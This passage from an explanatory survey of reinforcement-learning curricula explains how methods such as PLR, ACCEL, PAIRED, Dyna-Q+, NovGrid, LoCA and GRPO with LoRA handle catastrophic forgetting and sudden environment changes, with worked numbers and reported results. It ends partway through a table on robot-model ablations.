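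PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in ten of 16 Procgen games, compared with choosing training levels uniformly at random. These tests measured generalisation, not retention. PLR also requires a way to start the agent directly in any level, so a game with locked levels would need saved starting points.

### Learnability and learning progress

Some curricula score a level by the agent's success rate p instead of the critic's errors. The learnability of a level is

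learnability = p × (1 − p)

Success rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 give scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, because it then has both successes and failures to compare. For example, AdaCuRL trains language models by comparing several answers to the same problem, so the models learn nothing from the rewards when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

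A mastered level therefore drops out of training. Suppose the agent cleared level 1 on every attempt when the trainer last tested that level, and training on later levels has since cut its success rate there to 0.5. The learnability of level 1 is now at its maximum of 0.25, but its stored score is still 0. The level returns to training only if the trainer tests it again and finds that the success rate has fallen.

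If the agent has completely forgotten a level, recalculating learnability after a new test won't detect it, because a success rate of 0 gives a learnability of 0, the same as for a mastered or impossible level. The trainer has to compare the current success rate with an earlier one.

Learning progress is the change in the agent's return, or its success rate, since the last visit to a level. An improvement from 0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.2 and a drop from 0.9 to 0.4 scores −0.5, so a curriculum that ranks levels by the signed change puts the forgotten level last. The version tested by Gilewicz and colleagues also removes such levels first when the store of levels is full. Ranking by the size of the change, without its sign, would move a forgotten level towards the front. Either way, the trainer needs enough attempts to measure the change. With 10 attempts per visit and a true success rate of 0.5,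 the standard error of the difference between two visits is about 0.22.

### Editing and generating levels

ACCEL extends PLR by editing the levels it has stored:

1. Start with a store of easy levels.
2. Train the agent on stored levels with high scores.
3. Make small random changes to those levels.
4. Let the agent try the edited levels without training on them, and store the ones with the highest scores.

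For example, ACCEL might make a gap slightly wider or a step slightly higher. In *Towards Agent-Based Test Support Systems*, Ogbodo, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used ACCEL to train an agent that places sensors for vibration tests. They explain that the method assumes small edits change a level's learning potential only slightly, so an edited version of a useful level is likely to be useful too.

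PAIRED trains a network to generate levels and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, to play them. The generator's reward is the regret, which PAIRED estimates as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The regret is zero if both agents fail on an impossible level or both clear an easy one. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the regret is 0.7. The generator therefore learns to make levels that are possible but still too hard for the protagonist.

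Yuan and colleagues object that training the extra agent takes a lot of computation and that regret measures how much an agent could improve in theory, not how much it actually learns. They add that PAIRED is still vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting. This may be partly because, under the formula, a level that both agents have forgotten how to clear has zero regret, so the generator gets no reward for producing it again.

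PACE scores a level by how much one training update on it changes the policy's weights. In the paper that introduced it, PACE achieved an aggregate score of 0.964 on unseen mazes, compared with 0.808 for the best of the older methods. But a large change in the weights can also damage other skills, as happened with the first update on level 2 of the doorway game.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) used a language model to write new levels as programs for Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and fights through dungeons. The method, DiCode, picks a level that the agent clears at least half the time but whose existing follow-ups it clears less than a quarter of the time, and the language model then writes another follow-up. The agent's average return was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative, and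 it won some late-game fights that agents trained with the earlier methods never won.

DiCode always devotes 20% of practice to the full game, which keeps the agent from becoming good only at the specially written levels but doesn't guarantee practice on any particular old level. If the agent clears level 6 reliably but makes no progress on level 7, a trainer who builds levels by hand can also add a level of intermediate difficulty.

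### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Most of these methods were tested in mazes and other simple worlds. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a much broader comparison of 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. They ran each curriculum five times on each robot, for a total of 350 runs, all with PPO. For any one robot, every curriculum had the same number of training steps. Each level was a patch of ground defined by eight numbers, such as its slope, the height of its steps and the width of its gaps. A robot succeeded if it travelled a set distance without falling.

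They tested the final policies on four test sets: random levels at a quarter, half and full difficulty, and structured terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches, that none of the curricula had used in training. For each of the 20 combinations of robot and test set, they identified a top group, made up of the best curriculum and every other one that was not significantly worse.

Their version of Rudin and colleagues' terrain curriculum assigned one level to each set of 32 robots. A set moved up when at least half its robots succeeded, moved down when they covered too little distance, and went to a random difficulty after passing the top level. This curriculum was in 13 of the 20 top groups, more than any other, and ACCEL was in 11. Training on uniform random levels was in none, even when the test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels.

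The table shows success rates for two of the robots. "Easy levels only" means levels at a tenth of full difficulty. In the mixed curriculum, each level had a random difficulty.

| Curriculum | Go1, random levels at quarter difficulty | Go1, held-out terrain | Barkour, random levels at quarter difficulty | Barkour, held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random levels | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
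| Easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PLR scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On Go1's random levels, training on easy levels alone did about as well as the terrain curriculum (61.6% against 62.3%), so the easy start may explain much of the curriculum's advantage on these fairly mild levels. On held-out terrain, however, training on easy levels alone reached only 38.6%, compared with 45.8% for the curriculum.

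PLR started with levels of full difficulty, which may have been too hard for robots still learning to walk. It also used some of its steps to try levels without training on them. These trials took up a fifth to a quarter of all steps in the methods that keep a store of levels.

The terrain curriculum was not in any top group for Spot, the fifth robot. All 14 curricula scored between 14.1% and 17.9% for Spot on random levels at quarter difficulty. Small differences in the top groups are also uncertain, because each curriculum had five runs and the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

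Gilewicz and colleagues measured the robots' final skill but did not track whether they lost skills along the way. They also did not test a version of the terrain curriculum without demotion or random restarts. The results make the terrain curriculum a good default for training a capable agent, but they don't show that the random restarts prevent forgetting.

### When the agent's own errors distort the curriculum

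Scores based on the critic's errors can become misleading if the critic stops learning well. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues investigated this in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (November 2026), using Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles. Levels come in three sizes, and larger ones can contain more shapes, joints and thrusters.

In the large levels, PLR kept prioritizing levels with a low success rate and low learnability. Meanwhile, the agent's weights grew, its features became less varied, and its critic got worse at predicting which situations would lead to higher returns. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that the agent may have become less able to learn from the levels that PLR chose.

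They then changed how the agent learned without changing the curriculum. They limited the size of the weights and made the critic predict probabilities for different ranges of return instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved results with PLR, ACCEL, selection by learnability and random levels. In a longer run on small levels, the standard agent's return declined after 2 billion steps, while the modified agent's kept improving up to 5 billion.

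The researchers also trained agents with PLR on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, and tested them throughout on medium levels designed by people. After returning to small levels, the standard agent lost much of what it had gained on medium ones, while the modified agent kept more. The curriculum and its store of levels worked the same way for both, so extra revisits can't explain the difference. But the researchers tested on only one set of levels, and they note that the test can't distinguish forgetting from lost plasticity.

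If a curriculum keeps choosing levels on which the agent isn't improving, the trainer should test how fast a newly initialized network learns those levels before redesigning the curriculum.

### Does spaced repetition work?

People learning vocabulary often review a word just before they are likely to forget it, and wait longer after each successful review. Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this could work for reinforcement learning agents. They trained a PPO agent to cross a small grid world with obstacles until it succeeded 80% of the time. They then trained it in an empty grid until its success rate on the crossing task fell to 10% or less, and repeated the cycle several times.

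In 6 of 10 seeds, the agent took longer to forget the task each time it relearned it, much as people do. In the other 4, it forgot and relearned the task at a fairly regular pace. Repetition can therefore make a skill last longer, but it may not do so in any single run.

Speckmann and Eimer then used two methods of spaced repetition to choose among 15 grid-world tasks. In the Leitner system, a solved task moves up one stage out of five and a failed one returns to the first. SuperMemo repeats tasks sooner if the agent solved them poorly. Neither did better overall than PLR, which had the highest average at the end and varied least between seeds. But the results of all the methods overlapped considerably, and even choosing tasks at random came close. SuperMemo was much better than PLR on some tasks, and random choice was best on others.

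One likely reason is that none of these methods accounts for how practising one task can also preserve another. Speckmann and Eimer alternated training on one of two related tasks, Unlock and DoorKey, with training on the empty grid. Whichever task they trained, performance on the other rose and fell with it. But practising Unlock helped DoorKey more than practising DoorKey helped Unlock, so Unlock is the better one to practise when training time is limited. In another pair, practising GoToDoor somewhat improved performance on GoToObject, but practising GoToObject had no clear effect on GoToDoor.

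Similarity between levels may not predict these effects very well. In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023, posted online in 2026), Graham trained agents to find short routes through networks of connected points. The agents used Q-learning, with action values stored in a table instead of a neural network. They trained for 2,500 episodes on one network of points, then for 2,500 on an altered version. Graham compared how many steps they needed on the original network before and after training on the altered one.

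Across 100 trials at each of three network sizes, Graham found no significant independent effect of task similarity on forgetting. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for both the most and the least similar networks, but results varied greatly and few examples were at the extremes. The measure of forgetting also ignored the direction of change, so finding a shorter route counted as forgetting. The thesis doesn't establish that similarity is irrelevant, especially for agents with neural networks, where levels share weights.

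A more direct way to choose which old levels to revisit is to make several copies of the current agent, train each briefly on a different old level, and test every copy on all the old levels. The most useful levels to revisit are those where training improves or preserves performance on many others. With 50 old levels, this takes 50 short training runs and 2,500 tests, so it makes sense to do it only occasionally or for a few levels.

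### A worked unlocking rule

The following rule combines a promotion threshold, regular practice on old levels and a demotion test. None of the studies above tested this exact combination, so the numbers are starting points. The rule assumes the trainer can start the agent directly in any unlocked level.

1. **Practice.** In every round of 1,000 episodes, spend 800 on the newest level and divide 200 evenly among the old ones.
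2. **Promotion.** After each round, test the newest level 50 times. If the agent clears it at least 40 times, run a second test of 50 attempts. Unlock the next level only if the agent passes both.
3. **Demotion.** Test every old level 50 times as well. If the agent clears one fewer than 30 times, give that level half of the newest level's practice until the agent again clears it at least 40 times out of 50.

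An agent with a true success rate of 70% passes a single promotion test about 8% of the time, but passes two in a row only 0.6% of the time. An agent with a true success rate of 90% passes two in a row about 98% of the time.

The demotion threshold is lower so that small random changes don't keep moving a level in and out of extra practice. If the agent still clears an old level 80% of the time, the test gives a false alarm about 3 times in 10,000. If its true success rate has fallen to 50%, a single test detects the drop about 90% of the time. The test also detects levels the agent has completely forgotten, which learnability would miss.

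Here is how the rule might work for an agent that has just unlocked level 5. The middle columns show successes out of 50.

| After round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 12 | 800 episodes on level 5, 50 on each old level |
| 2 | 46 | 44 | 27 | 40 | 24 | 400 on level 5, 450 on level 3, 50 on each other level |
| 3 | 47 | 45 | 42 | 41 | 33 | 800 on level 5, 50 on each old level |
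| 4 | 47 | 46 | 43 | 40 | 43, then 41 | Unlock level 6; 800 on level 6, 40 on each old level |

After round 2, the agent fails the demotion test on level 3, but it keeps practising level 5 because stopping altogether could make it forget what it has just begun to learn there. If the agent gets worse at several old levels at once in a game that sends it back to the start after every defeat, the trainer should retrain it on the earliest of those levels first. Such a game also needs stricter thresholds, perhaps 95 successes out of 100 for promotion and fewer than 85 for demotion.

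With five levels, the tests add at least 250 attempts to every 1,000 training episodes. With 40 levels, testing would take longer than training, so the trainer can instead test five old levels per round, starting with those tested least recently. Results from ordinary practice also give early warning of forgetting, though they may look worse than test results because the agent is still trying random actions.

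If performance on old levels keeps falling, the trainer can increase their share of practice or add one of the retention methods described earlier, such as cloning. If the agent makes no progress on the newest level after several rounds, more practice on old levels is unlikely to help, and an easier version of the new level may be more useful.

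## Adapting when an obstacle appears without warning

A curriculum moves the agent between levels, but a level can also change after the agent has learned to play it well. For example, a designer may alter level 3 so that a familiar door no longer opens, without any on-screen sign of the change. The agent's policy, its stored experience and any model it has learned of the level are then partly wrong, though still mostly right.

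### A path closes, a path opens

Two small mazes show why some changes are much harder to discover than others. They come from early work on Dyna, which Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described as a way to combine trial and error with planning. One version, Dyna-Q, repeats three operations:

1. Take an action and update its value from the result.
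2. Record the result in a model, a table that gives the next position and the reward for each action in each position.
3. Choose several earlier actions at random, look up their results in the model, and update their values as if the agent had just taken them.

In the blocking maze, the agent moves from a start to a goal through a gap at one end of a wall. After 1,000 steps that gap closes and another opens at the far end, which makes the route longer. In the shortcut maze, a shorter route opens after 3,000 steps and the old one stays open. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course handout, reproduces the standard textbook's results for both.

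When the gap closes, the agent discovers the change by bumping into the new wall on its usual route. Its model now records that this step no longer moves it, and planning lowers the values of the steps leading up to the wall. The agent then loses time wandering until it finds the other gap.

In the shortcut maze, the usual route still works after a shorter one opens. The agent's model still has a wall where the gap now is, so more planning only strengthens its preference for the old route. Random actions rarely help. Suppose the agent moves in one of four random directions 10% of the time and needs five particular steps in a row, all against its preference, to reach the gap. Each step has a 2.5% chance, so the chance of all five is about 1 in 100 million. In the textbook experiment, Dyna-Q never switched to the shortcut.

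Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the rewards that the agent uses in planning:

planning reward = reward in the model + k × √τ

Here τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that position. With k = 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000.

A bonus of 0.1 can outweigh a reward of 1 at the goal because τ resets only when the agent tries the action in the real environment. In planning, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by pushing against the old wall. With a discount factor of 0.95, these bonuses add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2, so the agent goes to try the wall. If the wall is still there, the attempt resets τ and removes the bonus. If the wall has gone, the model records the gap and planning can find the shortcut.

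Dyna-Q+ did better than Dyna-Q in the blocking maze even before the change, probably because the extra exploration helped it find a good route sooner. But the agent also keeps testing dangerous actions and walls that never open. After a million steps, the exploration bonus for jumping into a pit reaches 1, which cancels a penalty of 1.

Dyna-Q+ also needs a counter for every action in every position, which is impractical for an agent that receives images and rarely sees the same one twice. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski derived bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and tested them in mazes with movable barriers. Prioritised level replay uses a related idea when it favours levels the agent has not played for a long time.

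### NovGrid and its measures

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) offers a wider range of such tests. It runs a grid world normally until a chosen episode, then changes the rules without telling the agent. In one test, a yellow key opens a door at first, but later only a blue key does. Everything looks the same as before, so the agent has to try the yellow key to discover that it no longer works.

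They call such changes novelties and sort them by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, for example when a door needs two keys instead of one. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when lava becomes harmless. A delta requires different actions but about the same number of them, as with the blue key. The change may affect an object, such as the door, or an action, such as how far one forward step carries the agent. NovGrid includes 11 ready-made novelties and four measures:

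- **Resilience** is how much better the old policy does than random play in the changed world, before any new learning.
- **One-shot adaptive performance** is the agent's score after learning from one episode.
- **Adaptive efficiency** is the number of steps until performance levels off again.
- **Asymptotic adaptive performance** is the level it finally reaches.

As a baseline, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door. After the keys switched roles, its old policy scored 0.05, compared with zero for random play. One episode of learning raised the score to 0.22. About 300,000 steps after the switch, the score levelled off at roughly 0.8, which was lower than before the switch.

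Balloch's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), uses the same four names as the NovGrid paper but defines resilience as the agent's best score before the change minus its score just after. A high value is therefore bad in the thesis, although it is good in the NovGrid paper.

### Noticing the change

An agent that keeps learning can adapt to a closed door without detecting that something has changed. Detection is still useful, because the agent can use it to decide when to explore more, discard old data or save its current policy.

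An agent can detect a new obstacle by comparing its predictions with results. WorldCloner, an agent from Balloch's thesis, raises an alarm when one of its predictions fails twice in a row. This works well in a deterministic environment. But if a sticky lock fails 20% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 attempts is about 97%. Waiting for five failures in a row reduces that chance to about 2%, but the agent then needs five attempts to notice that a door really is locked.

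Another approach is to detect changes from the rewards. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Adaptive Continual Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Contextualization*, review several detectors, including one that compares a short-term average of rewards with a long-term one and protects the old skills with EWC when the two diverge. They point out that if the old skills help at first in the new conditions, rewards may not fall. The detector then misses the change, and the agent may overwrite those skills later.

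CUSUM (cumulative sum) accumulates evidence over several attempts. For an agent that normally fails 10% of the time, a detector could add 0.7 to a running total after each failure and subtract 0.3 after each success, without letting the total drop below zero. A few successes then cancel out a single chance failure. If the door closes and every attempt fails, a total that starts at zero passes 2 after three attempts.

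None of these detectors responds to a shortcut that the agent has not tried, because its usual actions still produce the usual results.

### Exploring again

Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions with added exploration methods. Each agent first learned a task, then had to adapt to an unannounced change. The table shows the average number of steps, in millions, that five of these agents needed to reach 95% of their best performance after the change.

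| Method | Blue key replaces yellow | Harmless lava becomes deadly | Walls become lava | Walking robot's thigh gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.50 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| DIAYN | 1.52 | 3.65 | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 | 0.77 | 4.18 |

NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights. RE3 rewards the agent for visiting varied situations, and DIAYN trains it to behave in varied ways. ICM rewards it when its actions have results it can't predict. Balloch concludes that randomness and variety help most, and the NoisyNets results support this fairly well. However, RE3 was slower than plain PPO on the robot. The averages also include only runs that learned both the old and the new task, so a method that often failed to adapt could still look fast.

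The shortcut results need even more care. When deadly lava became harmless, six of the 11 agents had the same average, about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. They probably met the 95% criterion at the first measurement, whether or not they had found the shortcut. In a similar maze later in the thesis, the old route earned 0.972 and the shortcut 0.991. The reward there was 1 − steps/640, so the shortcut reduced the journey from about 18 steps to 6 but raised the reward by only 2%.

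Balloch reports that NoisyNets, one of the best methods on the other changes, failed to find the shortcut across lava, while DIAYN did well. Small random variations may be enough to adjust a walking robot's stride but too small to get an agent across lava it has learned to avoid.

### Discarding stale experience

A replay buffer that protects old skills can also slow adaptation to a new obstacle. Suppose the buffer contains 10,000 cases in which the yellow key opened the door and 100 recent cases in which it didn't. A model trained on random samples from this buffer will predict that the key works 99% of the time.

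The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test isolates this problem. An agent can reach either of two goals, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. It first trains from starting points throughout the environment. The reward at the better goal then drops to 1, and the agent encounters this change while training only in a small zone around that goal, which it can't leave. Researchers then test it from starting points throughout the environment. To do well, it must head for the other goal from places it hasn't visited since the change.

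*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced an earlier version of the test. MuZero, a planning agent with excellent results on Atari, did badly on it. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test and applied it to PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images. As noted earlier, both agents failed with a full replay buffer and with an emptied one.

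Wan and colleagues also found failures that the buffer did not cause, in small agents that stored their models in tables. One updated only the value of its current position, so its plans for the rest of the world stayed out of date. Another predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep following its old policy. An agent that predicted one step ahead and updated randomly chosen positions adapted well.

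After the change, the agent with no model kept going to the old goal and received a reward of 1, while the two failing agents mostly moved back and forth and received nothing. A partly corrected model can therefore lead to less reward than repeating the old behaviour without a model.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, proposed deleting old experience only where new experience has arrived:

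1. Early in training, let the agent act at random and train a network to judge how close two states are. States that are one action apart should count as close.
2. When the agent records a new step, find the stored steps that began in nearby states.
3. If their number has reached a fixed limit, delete the oldest.
4. Add the new step.

If the limit is 50, for example, 50 failed attempts at the door would remove all the old successes there but leave experience from other rooms untouched.

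PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all passed LoCA with this buffer. DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the changed goal, where the correct value was 1. It predicted 1 with a small ordinary buffer but forgot the reward at the other goal. With the new buffer, it predicted the changed reward correctly and its model stayed accurate enough elsewhere. The new buffer also stored less data, keeping about 30,000 steps in one task, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

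Sometimes it's enough to blank out a step's outdated reward instead of deleting the whole step. The researchers did this for PlaNet and DreamerV2 because both train on sequences. The agents could then still learn from the old sequences how their actions moved them around.

Testing an agent soon after a change can miss a later drop in performance. In a small grid world, agents with very large ordinary replay buffers came close to the best possible performance after the change, then got worse as new data replaced their stored experience of other areas.

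These experiments changed only rewards and used worlds that were easy to explore. A closed door changes how many actions separate two places, so the agent would have to keep updating its measure of closeness, as Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes two harder versions of LoCA. Both have random rewards, and one also changes the results of the agent's actions, which is closer to a blocked path.

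### Updating the policy

Once an agent has a correct model, it can practise in simulation instead of failing repeatedly in the real environment. WorldCloner stores its model as rules. For example, a rule might predict that a door will open when the agent stands in front of it with the yellow key and chooses "unlock". When the prediction fails, the agent deletes or narrows the rule, so the yellow key no longer leads to the goal in simulation. The value of standing at the door with that key falls, and the agent starts to explore. When the blue key works, the agent can create a new rule from that single success.

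Balloch compared WorldCloner with PPO and DreamerV2 on three changes to the world, with three runs each. The table shows how many steps each agent needed in the changed world to adapt.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key replaces yellow | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

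DreamerV2 needed the fewest steps to adapt to the key change, but it made 382 million policy updates, compared with 1.63 million for WorldCloner. It never found the lava shortcut, even after 2.5 million further steps. DreamerV2 trains its policy entirely inside its world model, which still predicted that lava was deadly. A much less powerful agent failed in the same way in the shortcut maze.

All three agents reached a final score of about 0.97 on the key change, but at different speeds. WorldCloner had an advantage because it received the type, colour and position of every object to learn its rules from. It also worked in a simple, deterministic world, where such rules are easy to learn. Balloch found that a mix of 40% simulated and 60% real experience worked well, while more simulation prevented full recovery.

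Another way to speed up adaptation is to leave irrelevant details out of the model. *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, presents experiments by Alver and Precup in which an agent learned to reach a goal while balls moved in another room. The rules then changed so that the goal gave a reward only if the agent had picked up a key. An ordinary model-based agent failed to adapt. The agent that adapted fastest had trained with balls of several colours and had learned its features only by predicting values, which encouraged it to ignore the balls.

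Balloch also tested changes to how a Dreamer agent samples its experience. The resulting method, DOPS, trains the world model mainly on new or badly predicted experience. It trains the critic on simulated sequences with large errors in the value estimates, and the actor on simulated sequences with small errors. When a walking robot's thigh shrank from 0.3 to 0.175 metres, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as uniform sampling. It was no faster than Curious Replay, the method it builds on, but its results varied less.

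Slow adaptation may have a simpler cause, which is worth checking for before trying any of these methods. Many training programs reduce exploration or the learning rate over time, and Wan and colleagues note that this can prevent an agent from adapting to any change.

### Keeping the old policy in case the door opens again

LoCA and NovGrid measure only how well the agent does in the current version of the world. But a collapsed bridge may be repaired, and an agent that has overwritten its old policy must then relearn the old route.

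Zhang and colleagues designed DaCoRL for worlds whose earlier conditions can return without notice. It groups periods with similar dynamics into contexts and gives each context its own output head on a shared network. At the start of a new period, it estimates which context applies:

- The weight of a known context is the number of earlier periods in that context times how well the context explains the new observations.
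- The weight of a new context is a constant α times how well a typical new context would explain them.

The probability of each context is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose the door has been open in eight periods and closed in one, and α is 1. If the new observations are 20 times as likely with a closed door as with an open one, and twice as likely under a new context as with an open door, the weights are 8 for open, 20 for closed and 2 for a new context. The probability that the door is closed again is 20/30, or about 67%, and the agent can return to what it learned the last time the door was closed. A higher α would make the agent more likely to start a new context.

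Separate heads don't protect the shared layers, so DaCoRL also uses distillation to preserve the old outputs. Zhang and colleagues report that DaCoRL learns more stably and performs better overall than existing methods on robot navigation and walking tasks.

DaCoRL assumes that each set of conditions lasts long enough for the agent to finish learning. This may be reasonable for a seasonal change to a game map, but not for a drawbridge that opens and closes every minute. If α is too high, the agent may treat familiar conditions as new and learn the same skill twice. If it is too low, the agent may put open and closed doors in one context and average two incompatible policies. A recurrent agent like the one that did well in Forager may handle rapid changes better.

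A trainer can also save a copy of the policy after every alarm. At the next alarm, the trainer runs each saved copy for 20 attempts before starting any new training. With five copies this takes 100 attempts, which is worthwhile if one of them still clears the level.

### Testing an agent before the game changes

A trainer can check for these problems by making three altered versions of a level that the agent already clears. The first closes the usual route and leaves a longer one open, the second adds a shorter route, and the third changes which key opens a door. The trainer should continue training a separate copy of the agent in each version and test it immediately after the change, after one episode and at regular intervals. The tests should measure the steps to the goal as well as the reward, since the reward may hardly change when the agent misses a shortcut. Undoing each change afterwards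 shows how quickly the agent recovers its old performance.

If an agent with a large replay buffer adapts slowly to the closed route, stale data is a likely cause, and deleting old experience near the obstacle is a good first remedy. A PPO agent has no such buffer, so adding noise to its weights is more promising. If the agent only misses the shortcut, doing nothing may be acceptable, because the agent still clears the level and constant exploration could take more time than the shorter route would save. When designers know they have opened a new route, they can start some training episodes beside it.

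## Training a large pretrained model on tasks in sequence

Most of the agents described so far were small networks, and many started with random weights. Training can also start from a large pretrained model, which may clear level 1 in half its attempts before it has practised the game. Researchers disagree about whether such models need protection against forgetting. Some found that these models forgot almost nothing during plain sequential fine-tuning, while others found heavy forgetting.

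### GRPO and LoRA

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train large models by reinforcement learning. It is on-policy and resembles PPO, but it has no critic:

1. Let the model make several attempts at the same task, for example eight.
2. Give each attempt a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Calculate each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
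4. Make the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely, while limiting the size of the change as PPO does.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success in only about 8% of its groups, so GRPO works best on levels that the model already clears occasionally.

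Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each large matrix of weights:

new matrix = old matrix + B × A

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, LoRA's correction to it is the product of B, which has 32 columns, and A, which has 32 rows. B and A together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. The trainer can add the correction to the old matrix after each level, so the network doesn't grow. But the next correction then changes the same matrix, so the levels don't have separate weights.

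### RL's Razor

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers or demonstrations from another source, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this difference is why models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. A new task often has many solutions, and a model that learns from its own attempts tends to find one close to what it already does.

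Suppose an agent must jump or climb to get past a wall in a level. The old policy jumps 60% of the time, climbs 10% of the time and otherwise stands still. A reinforcement learner tries jumping six times as often as climbing, so it might end up jumping 85% of the time and climbing 14%. A model that copies a human who always climbs might climb 98% of the time and jump 1%. Both get past the wall in 99% of attempts, but the model that copies the human has changed far more from the old policy.

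Shenfeld and colleagues measure this change with the KL divergence, which has the same formula as the policy cloning loss described earlier. In this example, the divergence is about 0.8 for the reinforcement learner and 3.2 for the copy. They propose that the divergence, averaged over situations from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters (weights) on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with GRPO, and tested them on unrelated tasks. The models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier performance. The supervised models improved on the new task only when they also lost much of their earlier performance.

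The best evidence for the explanation comes from a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. They then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's old answers and used it for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the solution the network reached, not from the method itself.

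Another proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting is that the model also learns from wrong answers. But on-policy training caused less forgetting whether or not it included wrong answers. The experiments are less informative about long task sequences, because each model learned only one new task.

### Robot models that hardly forget

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters on sequences of five tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. In one sequence, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place each time, such as on a cookie box or in a drawer.

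Before the sequence began, the model had been trained on ten demonstrations and succeeded in 56.9% of attempts. It was then trained on each task for 10,240 episodes, using GRPO and LoRA, with a reward only for success. The table gives averages over three seeds. In the five unseen tasks, the bowl started in other places, and the model initially succeeded 51.5% of the time.

| Method | Final average | Forgetting (points) | Unseen tasks |
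|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| EWC | 66.1% | 0.7 | 52.6% |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2% | 0.6 | 49.2% |
| A separate LoRA correction for each task | 79.6% | 0.0 | 51.5% |
| Joint training | 85.8% | – | 51.2% |

EWC had almost no forgetting to prevent, so its penalty only made learning harder. Sequential fine-tuning matched joint training once the researchers doubled the training on its weakest task. Forgetting averaged less than 2 percentage points when they changed the cameras, lighting, robot position or task order, and when they used two other robot models. A sequence of 30 tasks gave similar results.

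They then removed one ingredient at a time. The "just after training" column is calculated from the final average and the forgetting.

| Training | Before the sequence | Just after training on each task | Final average | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | 81% | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 93% | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Small network with 12 million parameters | 66.8% | 22% | 13.1% | 11.4 |
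| All weights trained, no LoRA | 56.9% | 40% | 7.3% | 40.9 |

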